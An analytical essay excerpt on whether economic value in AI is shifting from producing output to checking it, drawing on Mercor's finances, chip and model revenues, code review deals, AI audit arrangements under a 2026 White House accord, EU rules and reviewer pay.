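Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish two types. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do with a result, which includes recognising good work. In a simple version of their model, a person keeps improving a product until no further opportunity comes to mind. If γ is the chance of noticing the next one and each improvement is worth M, the expected total is:

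value = γM / (1 − γ)

In this model, better tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable. If a new tool raises M from $100 to $150, someone with a γ of 0.5 gains $50, while someone with a γ of 0.9 gains $450.

Payoff judgement becomes more valuable only if the tool makes the work more likely to succeed. It may not, because people put in less effort when they have help, and that loss can outweigh the tool's contribution. Payoff judgement is the closer of the two to checking, so the model supports premise 5 less than it supports the idea that value moves to people who know what to work on next.

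There is little direct evidence on this distinction. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition that gave randomly chosen participants an AI tool. The tool improved the clarity of weaker debaters, and the credibility, rhetoric and refutations of stronger ones. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity depends on execution and the other qualities on judgement, but the experiment didn't measure judgement separately.

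The two groups of economists also disagree about how long human judgement will stay scarce. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools can make full automation less likely, because a fully automatic system needs people to specify their judgement in advance, and better tools raise the value of people who can adapt. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to learn this kind of judgement. They see time as the lasting limit, because a person who can judge the work of one agent can't judge the work of a hundred at once.

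Goldfarb concedes part of this in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast. He agrees that a model with enough data can learn to predict human judgement, and that people then "move up the stack" to decisions the model can't yet make. But he doubts that there will always be enough data, and notes that people's tastes change. He also describes judgement as deciding whether reducing an error is worth the effort. A firm has to decide this before it buys any check, since the $40 and the $4 both depend on how much a wrong answer would cost it.

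## Who is paid for checking so far

If value is moving from producing to checking, as premise 5 claims, companies that sell checks should be taking a growing share of what customers spend on AI and keeping a good part of it as profit. A company's valuation can't show this, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn later. Revenue is better evidence, and profit margin is better still.

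OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The same figure for Mercor, one of the largest companies selling human judgement to AI developers, reached about $2 billion in June.

### Experts who grade answers and write tests

Mercor pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge models' answers, and sells those judgments for training and testing. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited by the Chinese news site Phoenix (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build large general-purpose models.

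When a lab pays Mercor $100 for expert judgements, the contractors who make them get roughly $67. Mercor keeps $33, which has to cover its other costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 33% in the second quarter, up from about 27% in 2025.

Some of that money goes back to the companies that supply models and computing. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

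The labs could do much of this work themselves by hiring experts directly, and some have moved toward doing so. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor's. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta had also been a customer of Mercor until a security breach. Mercor kept growing without Meta, but nine-tenths of its revenue comes from one kind of customer, so that growth could be undone if a few labs stopped buying from it.

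A second threat is software that does the checking. In a training environment, an AI agent practises in a copy of a real program, and code checks whether it completed the task. Some researchers expect such environments to partly replace human feedback. Mercor now sells them too, having bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. An environment can keep checking work after the experts who helped design it have been paid, so Mercor needs a steady supply of new tasks to check.

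Investors seem to think Mercor will find customers beyond the model builders. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, ten times its annualized revenue in June. Mercor forecasts that its gross margin will rise to 56% by 2030 and that the model builders' share of its revenue will fall below a third, as ordinary companies start to buy tests of their AI agents. It already lists Citi and other financial firms as customers.

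Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that only 208 of 923 occupations include a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. Coverage is high in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and low among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor benefits if people believe a lot of testing is still needed, and its count doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the missing tests.

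### Growth and profit compared with models and chips

Mercor's growth may mean that value is shifting towards checking or, more simply, that labs are spending more on everything. To tell which, one would have to know whether checking is growing faster than the rest of the industry.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. Mercor grew much more slowly, by 70% in the first half of the year, but it sped up during the spring. Foody said in July that Mercor's annualized revenue had doubled in four months, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat from September to November. Neither period is long enough to establish a trend.

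Chips bring in far more than either. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $57 billion for the three months to October 2025. At a yearly rate, the companies compare as follows:

| Company | Mainly sells | Annualized revenue | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $228 billion (quarter to October 2025) | Gross margin of about 73% |
| OpenAI | Models | $50 billion (November 2026) | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter |
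| Mercor | Expert judgement and tests | $2 billion (June 2026) | Gross margin of 33% in the second quarter |

The gap between chips and the rest is too large to result from the figures' different dates, or from the many costs that an operating loss counts and a gross margin leaves out. The gap fits the view that profits stay with whoever supplies the computing power. OpenAI's losses also make its large revenue weak evidence that value stays with models, because the company may be charging less than its services cost to develop and run.

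### Proof checkers and code review

In formal verification, the check is hard to sell because Lean is free and anyone can run it on a finished proof. Harmonic, which makes the Aristotle system, raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Aristotle mainly searches for proofs that Lean will accept. If customers pay for that, they are paying mostly for a generator, although the free check lets them trust its output.

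Chip design has an older market for verification. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million, because a mistake in a finished chip is so expensive to correct. Chip designers now routinely pay well for software that looks for such faults before manufacture. Much of that money goes to companies that also sell the tools for designing chips, including Cadence and Synopsys, two of the main suppliers.

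The same thing may be happening in AI code review. CodeRabbit sells automatic reviews of code changes to software teams. TechCrunch reported that it raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of $550 million, roughly 35 times its annualized revenue of more than $15 million. A team that already has access to a strong model can ask it for a review, so an independent product has to be clearly better or easier to use.

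In December 2025 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, bought the code review company Graphite. Cursor can now offer reviews to developers who already write code with its product. This fits the view that value stays with the companies that have distribution. It also partly supports premise 5, because a company that sells a generator thought review was worth buying, but it doesn't support the idea that someone else will own the check.

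### Audits under the White House accord

Labs can't perform an independent audit themselves, which should make auditing the best protected of these businesses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, creates some demand for it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

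1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. An internal team that confirms the controls are working
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

Only the third layer, the external auditor, necessarily creates work for an outside firm. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

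The six companies haven't said what they will pay. Their combined spending would have to reach $500 million a year, or about $83 million per company, to equal even 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

The accord's wording may also keep prices down. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that wants only to meet the deadline could therefore choose a narrow, cheap audit, and customers would struggle to tell it from a thorough one. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open.

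The first arrangements suggest that trusted evaluators are scarce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR will get access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR again, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

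METR is a nonprofit and has historically evaluated models without taking payment from their developers, even though two of the leading labs want its services. Scarcity has brought it influence and access, but there is no sign so far of the high fees and profits that would follow from Premise 5.

Independence also limits what an auditor can earn from one client. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Suppose an audit firm has $20 million a year of other income and decides that no client should provide more than a tenth of its total income. It can then accept at most about $2.2 million a year from any one lab, however much its work is worth to that lab. Large firms such as Accenture can accept more, but their main advantage is their size and wide range of clients rather than skill at checking AI.

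Auditors also rely on the audited company for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as a third party's verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. If the law doesn't require this access, a developer can refuse the more thorough audit, so the auditor has little bargaining power.

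People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement, a community that has long worked on risks from AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Buyers have less reason to pay for a test if they doubt that it works.

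### Rules in Europe, certification and insurance

Binding rules could create a larger market than the accord. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give external evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports. Free access lowers evaluators' costs but doesn't provide income.

The EU's AI Act requires an outside body to assess high-risk AI mainly in products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers of credit-scoring and benefits systems can carry out the assessment themselves, so even a mandatory check can be done inside the company that makes the product. Fortune overstates the requirement when it describes the Act as requiring external assessments for high-risk uses such as lending, social benefits and medical care.

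Ordinary businesses, a separate group of buyers, may want the kind of report they already get about other software before they let an AI agent handle customers' data. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the agents. These tests could bring in steady income, because a certificate for last year's model is of little use once the developer has replaced that model.

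Catalini expects the companies that underwrite AI's failures to profit most, but established insurers have been cautious. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. This leaves an opening for specialists such as AIUC. It may also mean that experienced insurers think nobody can yet estimate the losses well enough to set a price. In that case, an early specialist could grow fast and then lose a great deal on a single fault that affects many customers at once.

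### Checking inside the price of a model

Outside companies' sales of checking understate how much it is worth, because the labs do much of the checking themselves. Customers pay for that work in the price of the model, so the money shows up as revenue for the company that makes the generator.

Checking can be a large but hidden share of what customers pay for. DeepSeekMath-V2 checked each of its first contest proofs 64 times, so more than 98% of its responses at that stage were checks. If a check takes about as much computing as a proof, a customer buying proofs made this way would be paying almost entirely for verification. DeepSeek would still record the whole sale as income from its model.

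The labs spend little on outside experts compared with what customers pay for models. At June's rate, Mercor's sales to model builders come to about $1.8 billion a year, spread across several labs. That is less than 4% of OpenAI's revenue alone. Mercor has competitors, so total spending on outside experts is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival customers' spending on models.

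Checking may therefore account for much of a model's value to customers, which fits premise 5. But the generator company collects the money, which is evidence against independent checkers earning it. Public accounts don't show how much of a model's price comes from checking and how much from generating, and the labs may not know either, since the same training improves both.

### What reviewers earn

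If checking were becoming more valuable, people who check work should eventually earn more than comparable people who produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports pay for the two groups separately in software. In May 2024, median annual pay was $133,080 for software developers and $102,610, or 23% less, for quality assurance analysts and testers.

The 23% gap was measured before most of the growth in AI-written code, so it can serve as a baseline. The comparison is imperfect because senior developers, who are counted as producers, do much of the most difficult reviewing. If premise 5 is right, the gap should shrink, or developers who spend most of their time on review should start to earn more than those who don't.

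Mercor's contractors seem better paid. The company said in October 2025 that they earned more than $85 an hour on average, compared with about $64 for the median developer. But many of them are doctors and lawyers who could earn a lot elsewhere, and contract work comes without guaranteed hours. The rate may reflect the cost of drawing them away from their usual jobs more than a premium for checking.

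The amount of work is also modest. Foody says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Two-thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, or roughly $80 per expert if split equally. At $85 an hour, the same sum would pay about 4,600 people to work full-time for those six months.
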